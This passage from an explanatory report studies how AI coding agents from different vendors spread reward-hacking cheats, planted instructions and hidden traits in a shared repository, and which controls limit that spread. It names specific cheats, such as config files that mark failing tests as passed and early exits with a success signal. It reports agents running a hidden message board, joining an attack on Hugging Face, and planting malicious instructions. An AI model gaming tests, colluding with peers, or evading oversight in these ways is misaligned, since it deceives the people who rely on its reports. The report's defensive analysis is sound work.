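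| Accepted cheats in view | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Luna's 44% is far above its usual rate when working alone, probably because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In another experiment, adding only that sentence led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat.

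Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. But agents can also learn how to pass by reading a cheat, however it is labelled. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then read them cheated as well. If agent B rejects A's pull request at the club, other agents may still be able to read the shortcut in it.

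Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if it was labelled accepted. When an honest agent left the warning above its own code in the shared record instead of in the chat, it made almost no difference.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Over three rounds, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

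Agents did not always keep cheating on later problems. None of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem in the networks cheated on it. In a smaller experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared. A hand-off from A to B may therefore spread cheating less than a long session does, as long as the files B reads don't contain the shortcut itself.

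None of these teams or networks mixed vendors. Luna supplied every agent in the first 14 experiments, and five of the six main models came from OpenAI. Vaid did show an accepted cheat to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and to two small open models, from Meta and Alibaba. The open models cheated more often after seeing it. Claude never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### Cheats that cross between vendors

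In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether bad behaviour spreads between models from different vendors. They trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, in a way that led the models to cheat on coding tests. They then gave code written by these two models to other models as examples while those models worked on different tasks.

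The Qwen agent mostly cheated by adding a configuration file that made failing tests show up as passed, and the Gemma agent mostly by ending the test program early with a success signal. The researchers counted a submission as a cheat only if it used a known trick, passed the ordinary check and failed a stricter one. The table shows how often each model cheated after reading ten examples. The last column covers cases where the model failed at first and could try again after seeing the error messages.

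| Model | Qwen's trick, first try | Gemma's trick, first try | Qwen's trick, after failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 0% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 19% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 12% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 19% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 15% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% | 25% |

A weak model can therefore mislead a much stronger one from another vendor. Hu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's trick spread further because the file looks like part of an ordinary test setup, while a bare command to exit looks out of place. The last column also shows that a model can seem immune until its first try fails. GPT-5.5 almost never cheated on its first try, but did so in a quarter of the cases where that try had failed.

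These results seem to contradict Vaid's, in which OpenAI's models copied cheats and Claude did not. But the two studies used different versions of the models, and Vaid's instructions explicitly forbade the cheat. Claude Opus 5 copied far less than Opus 4.7 on the first try, so a vendor's next release may behave quite differently, and neither study supports a lasting ranking of vendors.

Cheats can also become more persuasive as they spread. Hu and colleagues set up chains in which each agent learned from the previous agent's code. As copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on Gemma's trick, the comments they added justified it more often and more convincingly. The researchers then showed code from the sixth step to other models, including GPT-5.5. In the cases GPT-5.5 had initially failed, it cheated 29% of the time after seeing this code, compared with 4% after seeing Gemma's original code.

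Whether a cheat spreads or dies out depends on how many honest solutions it competes with. Suppose each agent reads k earlier submissions that passed the tests, and a small share x of those are cheats. The chance that an agent reads a cheat is then about kx. Let θ be the chance that it goes on to cheat successfully, and u the chance that an agent passes when it has read no cheats. About kxθ/u of the next round's passing submissions will be cheats, so each round multiplies their share by

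R = kθ / u

Cheating dies out if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1. Suppose agents read five submissions and copy a cheat 10% of the time. R is then 0.63 on an easy task that agents pass 80% of the time, and 1.67 on a hard task that they pass 30% of the time.

Each of the researchers' chains used copies of one model after the first step, but the formula suggests what mixing vendors might do. If half the agents on the hard task came from a vendor whose model never copied the cheat, and were otherwise the same, R would fall to 0.83 and cheating would die out. Adding a vendor whose agents copy readily would raise R. The number of vendors in a workspace therefore matters less than how readily each vendor's agents copy.

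### Shared libraries and message boards

The software around the agents can spread a cheat by itself. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm that tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found that redefining the symbols in a theorem turned an unproven conjecture into a trivial statement that the checker accepted. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a library where the other agents looked for good techniques. The swarm soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

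In July 2026, agents at OpenAI found a way to message each other. The company had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark and meant to keep them apart, but they all installed software from the same package server. Some discovered that they could leave messages there by creating folders with meaningful names. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR with help from Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They hoped to learn how the benchmark scored them so that they could trick it.

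More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task but wanted to help their "peers". Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and recruiters on the board pressed others to do the same. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board on 6 July by replacing the server, but agents had started new ones by 8 July.

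It is hard to say how much the board changed the agents' behaviour. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, often because they had been given an impossible task. METR studied only agents that used the board, so there is no comparison with similar agents that never saw it. The board clearly made the agents that used it more capable, though, because they shared stolen passwords and working attacks.

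All the agents that METR identified were OpenAI's. About 95% ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company never intended to release the model that mainly drove the incident. Many messages were strings of abbreviations that made little sense out of context, yet other agents seemed to understand them at once. METR suggests this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models. Another vendor's agents might therefore not have joined in so easily.

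Agents have also left each other material on public GitHub. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, giving them internet access and turning off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that publicly offered to work with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. Anderson identifies the agents that did this as copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI found, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI reports no case of one vendor's agent picking up material left by another vendor's agent.

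These agents shared no conversation or memory, and each run was supposed to be separate, but files that remained after a run were enough to connect them. The club's repository could connect agents in the same way, through any old branch or comment they can read.

### Planted instructions

In the same tests, an agent tried to plant malicious instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. It also sent people files meant to get them or their coding tools to run harmful code. The most serious attempts failed, partly because a human maintainer refused to approve a malicious pull request. An attack like this doesn't need to target a particular vendor, because any agent that opens the file reads the same text.

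A shared instruction file makes planted text especially dangerous. If a single AGENTS.md guides both of the club's agents, one added line reaches both, and both have good reason to follow it. The agents also can't verify from the line itself who wrote it. On OpenAI's message board, one agent mistakenly posted under another's name and set off an action nobody had intended. Some agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, though at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

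In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied text that spreads because each agent that adopts it passes it on. Six agents worked on a coding project with shared files, private messages and a memory file each. The researchers gave one agent a cause to promote, such as saving whales or putting AI in charge of people, and refined the wording over many rounds to maximise its spread. They counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly promoted the cause.

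Agents sometimes neglected the project for the cause. In one run, they dropped their coding work to set up a whale-sound archive, and in another they began to probe the system they were running on. Harmful causes generally spread less well than harmless ones. AI supremacy spread among copies of DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Few causes spread far when the first agent could reach the rest only through one intermediary. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune.

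Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited for now. Anderson suggests instead that researchers may not yet know how to simulate the ideas that would spread in a real swarm. The results also don't carry over easily to reward hacking. A message about whales has nothing to do with the task, so a warned agent can spot it, whereas a shortcut looks like working code and helps the agent finish. Most of Vaid's agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, despite explicit instructions not to.

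### Can an agent tell that another is unreliable?

An agent could limit the spread by learning which peers to trust. Anthropic tested this with a Claude agent that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, without seeing the conditions itself. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of the situation, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could work this out when two honest scouts contradicted the liar.

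As the liar lied more often, the share of correct decisions stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 but fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models. Newer models generally did better. The best of them can therefore largely discount a bad source, at least when the other sources are honest and report separately. That condition is hard to guarantee in a repository. If agents B and C have both copied A's mistake, three agents seem to agree, and an honest agent that contradicts them looks unreliable.

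Making agents more suspicious of each other would not solve this, because a more suspicious agent would also be more likely to dismiss the peer that has noticed the faulty test. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, but each agent also had its own fact that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

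Both experiments used only Claude models, and the scouts were scripts. The experiments don't show whether Claude would trust a Codex agent more or less than another Claude, or whether either vendor's agents can recognise a careless partner from the code it writes.

### Traits hidden in training data

A model can also pick up another model's traits from data that never mentions them, which researchers call subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, a "teacher" model with a preference for cats writes lists of numbers, and a "student" trained on those lists then names cats as its favourite animal more often. This requires training, so agent B doesn't acquire A's traits this way just by opening a file. B's vendor could, however, pass them on later by training a new model on public code that A wrote. Papadopoulos and colleagues also cite work in which interacting agents shifted each other's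 leanings through similar hidden associations, without either detecting it.

The first experiments suggested that subliminal learning works only if teacher and student start from the same base model. Newer results show that traits can pass between different models, but usually much more weakly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used lists of numbers to pass a preference for an animal between small open models. They counted the runs in which the student was more likely to name the animal than any comparison student whose teacher lacked that preference.

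| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Typical rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting values and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two separate families | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap with larger models. After training on a million number lists written by a Qwen model that favoured cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. Abilities may not transfer between model families at all. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), one Qwen model became better at counting letters by training on another Qwen model's answers to unrelated questions, but a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family did not improve.

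A likely reason is that the hidden signal depends on how a particular model represents a trait internally. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the signal in one model's output fitted that model's own internal patterns much better than another's. Different vendors train their models separately, which gives some protection. But most of these experiments used lists of numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences crossed between model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering. A repository's comments and documentation are closer to that prose than to lists of numbers.

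## What rules and tools keep a mixed workspace safe?

No vendor can make a mixed workspace safe by itself, because its training and settings govern only its own agents. The most dependable rules apply to every agent whether or not it cooperates, such as a server check that rejects any change that fails its tests. Experiments support agreeing on interfaces in advance and testing changes together. The case for restricted access, protected settings and better records comes mostly from ordinary security practice, and hardly anyone has tested these measures on agents from different vendors in one repository.

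### Assigning files and interfaces

If each file has one owner, two agents can't rewrite the same code at once. Interfaces need owners too, because an agent can break another's code without touching its files. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, Muku (2026) tested a planner that addresses both problems before work starts. Someone lists the files each task will change and the interfaces it relies on. The planner runs tasks at the same time only if they share no files, and it merges a change to an interface before the code that depends on it.

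In the main test, one agent renamed an invoice amount and changed it from dollars to cents while another wrote code to add up invoices. The branches merged cleanly, but the total was wrong unless the second agent knew about the change. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in every run without coordination, and also when vaguely warned that a teammate might be editing something. With the planner, it succeeded in all 15 runs. GPT-5-Codex succeeded in 5 of 5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 3 of 5.

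However, the planner also told the second agent exactly what the new field would look like, while the warning didn't include that detail. Muku didn't test a detailed warning that arrives late, so the benefit may come from the details more than from the planning. The results also cover each model separately, not mixed teams. In five runs of another test, no agent edited a teammate's file, although nothing prevented it. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

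Agents can also claim files as they go. Cho and Lee calculate that two agents choosing at random among five files will pick the same one 20% of the time. By the same formula, at least two of four agents will pick the same file 81% of the time. Their workspace rejects a claim on a file that another agent holds, but it doesn't block the agent from writing to the file. Agents typically broke the rules when a teammate stalled. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes claims that the system can enforce. An agent reserves the parts it plans to change and separately lists parts it might need, which stay open to others.

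Locks can't prevent an agent from redoing work that a teammate has already finished. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, simulated 32 agents that drew tasks from a common pool:

| Coordination | Finished work that repeated a completed task | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 2.33 |
| Locks | 64% | 3.84 |
| Locks and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 8.00 |

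These agents were simple programs, not language models, so real agents may benefit less. Sarkar says the next step is a test with agents from at least two vendors.

The main drawback of ownership is the planning it requires. Muku wrote the file lists by hand, and nobody has a reliable way to derive them from a task description. When two tasks need the same code, one agent may also have to wait. Mediratta and colleagues found that waiting adds little overhead with two agents. On tasks that changed the same code, agents taking turns used 18% more tokens than a single agent doing both, and solved 54% of the tasks. Agents working in parallel with the best messaging system used 123% more and solved 32%. But with a hundred agents taking turns, each would spend most of its time waiting.

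### One protected route into the main version

Mediratta and colleagues also tested whether agents could avoid conflicts if each had the official tests for its own task. On tasks that changed the same code, two Claude Opus 4.8 agents working separately produced changes that worked together only 38% of the time. A single agent with both tasks and all the tests succeeded 98% of the time. If an agent's change passes the tests for its own task, that is therefore weak evidence that the change is safe to merge, so the project has to test the combined code.

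A repository can enforce this by refusing direct changes to the main version, so that every change has to go through a pull request and pass the required tests. Suppose the tennis club's agents A and B each open a pull request on Monday, and both pass. Merging A's pull request alters the code that B's must work with, so B's test result is now out of date. A merge queue solves this by testing each pull request together with those ahead of it in the queue. Russo suggests merge queues for frequently changed parts of a project, but notes that their effect on agents' work still needs testing.

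Required approvals are meant to ensure that someone other than the author reads a change. When a volunteer asks Copilot to write code, the pull request comes from Copilot's account, so the volunteer could pass for an independent reviewer. GitHub therefore doesn't count that volunteer's approval toward the required number, according to its *Review output from Copilot*.

Administrators can weaken this protection by letting approvals from Copilot's reviewer count toward the required number, a newer option described in GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). If the club required one approval and turned this on, an agent's change could reach the main version before a second person had read it. The option is off by default, and new commits cancel the approval.

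Many projects have no such barrier in practice. Russo found that 9.6% of pull requests by agents were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of those by people in the same repositories.

Barriers slow work down, which creates pressure to remove them. When Copilot's agent opens a pull request, GitHub doesn't run automated workflows on it until a person approves them, because the workflows may have access to passwords. The agent then has to wait to find out whether its code passes the tests. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that removes both the wait and the protection.

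An agent can also get through the barrier by changing the tests. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, recommends automatic checks that flag deleted tests and weakened assertions. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* also advises people to write the tests for login and other security-critical code themselves. This takes time, but it removes the easiest way for an agent to get a cheat accepted, which other agents then copy.

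### Access, settings and instruction files

Limiting an agent's access reduces the damage it can do if it makes a mistake, follows a planted instruction or starts fighting another agent. In Anthropic's migration experiment, for example, agents could lock each other out only because they had administrator rights on the shared machine. OWASP advises giving an agent short-lived credentials for its current task and keeping it away from stored passwords and production systems. Copilot's cloud agent can push only to branches whose names begin with `copilot/`, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. It therefore can't overwrite a branch that belongs to Claude or Codex.

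The club also has to check what its agents can do together, since one agent may pass a password to another that can't read it directly. Tight limits sometimes interrupt work when an agent needs a file or website that nobody expected it to need. OWASP notes that many developers let their agents act without asking permission, which gives an agent all the developer's access.

Agents should not be able to change the settings that restrict them or other agents. File permissions alone can't easily prevent this on a volunteer's laptop, because an agent running under the volunteer's account can usually edit whatever the volunteer can. The club could run each agent in a container, an isolated environment on the same machine, where the settings are read-only. A person would then need a few more minutes to change a setting.

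GitHub offers large organisations a one-click rule that blocks changes to the files defining custom agents, according to its *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026). The rule covers files in `.github/agents`, so the club would need other rules for Claude Code's and Codex's settings. It takes effect only when someone sends a change to GitHub, so if B edits A's settings on the laptop, A's harness may read the new version long before the rule applies.

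Instruction files need similar protection, because one added line in AGENTS.md can redirect every agent that reads it. OWASP recommends treating such a change like a change to the system that builds and publishes the software, and requiring a named person to approve it. The same person could review the club's settings files and tests. Small corrections would then have to wait for approval, and the reviewer would have to judge instructions written in plain language, which no test can check.

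This advice is based on experience with similar attacks, and no experiment has measured how many harmful edits such reviews would stop. The question matters because instruction files are common. Russo found them in 169 of 316 repositories, but only 7 had a stated policy on contributions from agents.

### Which agent wrote this code?

When restrictions fail, the club needs to know which agent did what, and Git alone doesn't reliably show this. In _Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE_ (2026), language models wrote all the code for a computer-checked mathematical proof. Yet Git credits 2,314 of the project's 2,778 commits to people's accounts, and only 28.4% of all commits carry any mark of an agent.

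Software can't reliably identify unlabelled agent commits later. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories for *Agent or Human?*, removed the agents' marks, and tried to recognise agents' commits from what was left. Their best detector rated a random agent commit as more likely to be an agent's than a random human one 86% of the time. But agents accounted for only about 6% of the commits, so at most a third of those flagged were known to be by agents. Some of the others may have been unmarked agent work.

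*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) had more success with an easier task, identifying which of five agents wrote a pull request. Its method reached an F1 of 0.96, or 0.84 when every agent counts equally. Nearly all the useful clues came from how the agent described its change, and the code added very little. If agent B or a volunteer rewrites agent A's description, the best evidence of A's involvement is lost.

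It is better to record the author when the agent makes the commit. The usual co-author line is plain text, which anyone can add or delete. A cryptographic signature is harder to fake, because it requires a secret key and stops matching if someone alters the commit. Copilot's cloud agent now signs all its commits, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). Before that, it couldn't work in repositories that required signatures. A signature identifies the account behind a commit, but not the instructions the agent received or the files it read.

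Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format that tools from different vendors can use to record more of this in the same way. For each range of lines, a record can name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code. It can also include a hash, a short value computed from the lines, which helps tools find them if they move to another file. The draft does not specify where tools should store the records or how they should handle them when branches merge. It also has no field for a signature, so a false record can look just like a real one.

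Logs can show what happened before a commit, including failed attempts and work that an agent discarded. GitHub's audit log covers Copilot and other companies' agents on its platform, and each entry shows whether an agent acted and for which user. More detailed session records, with prompts, replies and commands, were in public preview in July 2026. They cover Copilot's own products and require a particular kind of enterprise account, according to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026). A tennis club probably wouldn't have that account or a matching record from Codex in a terminal.

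Sarkar instead keeps the log inside the repository. Any agent that uses the system can write to the log, and each entry's identifier depends on its contents, so later tampering is detectable. The log is still incomplete if an agent never reports its actions. Fuller logs also create a privacy risk, because prompts and command output can contain members' details or passwords.

### Tracing a £480 refund

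Suppose agent A adds refunds to the club's booking service while `length` still means hours. It writes `refund = length * 8`, which is correct at £8 an hour. On the same branch, agent B converts all lengths to minutes and changes the line to `refund = minutes * 8`. Agent C reviews and approves the pull request, and the first member to cancel a one-hour booking is refunded £480 instead of £8.

Git's `blame` command shows the commit that last changed each line, which in this case is B's. B ran on a volunteer's laptop and left no mark, so git names the volunteer. Even with the right name, the last agent to change a line isn't always the one that caused the fault. If A had used the wrong rate and B had only renamed the variable, `blame` would still point to B. An investigator needs several other records:

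| Question | Useful record | How it may get lost |
|---|---|---|
| When did the refund become wrong? | Every version of the line | The project combines the whole branch into one commit |
| Which agent and model made the change? | A signed record from the time of the commit | The agent adds no mark, or someone removes it |
| Why did B keep the hourly price? | B's prompt and session log, and AGENTS.md as it was that day | The log stays on the laptop or with the vendor |
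| What did C check? | The exact commit C approved, its comments and the test results | Only the word "approved" remains |
| Who let the change through? | The people who requested it, merged it and set the approval rules | Several agents use one shared account |

The repair depends on the answers. If AGENTS.md still described `length` as hours, the club should correct the file, because another vendor's agent might make the same error in B's place. If C received only the changed lines, it may not have had the information that £8 was an hourly price. If B deleted a refund test, the merge rules need attention.

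### Assessing agents where they work

Some of the faults in that example came from the repository, so testing each agent on a standard benchmark would not have revealed them. Russo's study, first released in June 2026, measured how much the time until someone merges or closes a pull request depends on the repository.

Russo studied 392 public repositories and found that differences between projects explained about 39% of the variation in how long agents' pull requests waited (95% confidence interval 24% to 52%). For example, one project might usually deal with them within a few hours, and another might take several days. The estimate adjusts for the agent and for features such as the size of the change and the project's popularity and age. Leaving out one unusual repository lowered it to 31%.

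The repository affected agents' waits more than people's. For waits of several hours, a repository one standard deviation slower than average multiplied the typical wait by about 2.8 for agents and 2.2 for people.

Comparing agents by pooling results from many projects can be misleading. Of the 392 repositories, 285 had pull requests from only one of the five agents, so an agent that seems quick may simply work for projects that merge quickly. Russo suggests trying an agent in the repository where it will be used. Russo expects such a trial to predict later problems, such as reverted changes, better than a benchmark score would, but nobody has tested that prediction yet.

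The study doesn't show that any repository is safer than another. A pull request merged after a minute may be trivial or may be dangerous code that nobody read, and a week's wait may mean careful review or an absent maintainer. The repository accounted for less of the variation where several agents worked (21%) than where only one did (47%), so the study gives no sign that the repository matters more when agents are mixed. Its data cover the first seven months of 2025 and can't show what causes the differences.

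Vaid's experiments are stronger evidence for testing safety in context, because a model that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. The club could therefore test both agents in a copy of its own repository, with its real instructions, permissions and old code. It could count deleted tests and overwritten work as well as finished tasks.

### A record of shared decisions

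Agents also need to know what the people on a project have already decided. In *Position*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (April 2026) proposed keeping a versioned record of such decisions next to the code. Each entry would contain the original request, its possible interpretations and the one a person chose. It would also link to the code that implements the decision, the tests that support it and the person who can change the decision. If the code changed later, the record would show that the old test results might no longer apply.

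They illustrate the idea with two hypothetical cases. In one, a team asks its agents to make slow tools "asynchronous" without breaking existing programs. One agent returns a job number, another changes only a function's outward form, so the caller still has to wait, and a third expects a message when the job is done. Each change passes its own tests, but the changes don't work together. In the other, an agent on an old branch gives a new component far broader access than the team now allows, and the tests miss it because they permit everything.

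The current version of the proposal includes working software and a small study with ten experienced programmers. They judged changes correctly in 18 of 20 cases when given plain extracts from the source files, and in all 20 when given an organised record. Both errors came from misunderstanding one of the answer labels. The cases were too easy to show whether the record helps.

Muku offers more direct evidence that recording a decision can change what an agent does. Its test repository contained two equally plausible login modules, and only a team decision determined which one to use. Agents in a later session chose the wrong module every time without a record of that decision, and the right one every time with it. The test was small and used only Claude models, but a stronger model would not have helped, because the answer wasn't in the code.

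A record like this takes work to maintain, and an outdated entry could mislead every agent that relies on it. Wang and colleagues would use it only for changes with wide consequences, such as those to shared interfaces or access rights. They accept that an ordinary versioned specification could serve the same purpose. For the club, a page stating that `length` means minutes and that courts cost £8 an hour might be enough, as long as someone has to approve changes to it.

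### What standards leave open

AGENTS.md can give agents from different vendors the same instructions, but it can't enforce them. If it contradicts a vendor's own instruction file, the outcome depends on the harness and the model.

There are also common protocols for communication. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect models to tools and data, and Google introduced Agent2Agent in 2025 for messages between agents. Muku points out that these protocols don't settle what information to send, which agents need it or in what order they should act. A protocol can deliver B's message that a change was approved, but A still has to check whether someone with the authority to approve it did so.

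There is a similar gap in identifying agents. GitHub can verify commits that Copilot signs, and Agent Trace can record the name of any vendor's model but doesn't prove that the name is correct. Neither provides a single reliable way to link any vendor's agent to the person it acts for, the permissions it had and the code it changed.

OWASP says every change should have a human owner, and that the developer who accepts and commits AI-written code is responsible for it. This gives the club a person to contact about the £480 refund. The rule works less well when one volunteer asked A for refunds, another asked B for the switch to minutes, and a third let C approve pull requests, because each may have made a reasonable decision without seeing the whole change. OWASP's advice is also not law, and it doesn't address how vendors should share the blame if their agents cause harm together. Agent Trace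 explicitly excludes legal ownership.

The club can at least decide in advance who is responsible for problems where the agents' work meets. One volunteer could be in charge of how `length` is defined and approve any change that affects it, whichever agent wrote the code. That wouldn't settle a dispute between vendors over who pays for the refund, but it would give someone the job of preventing similar problems.
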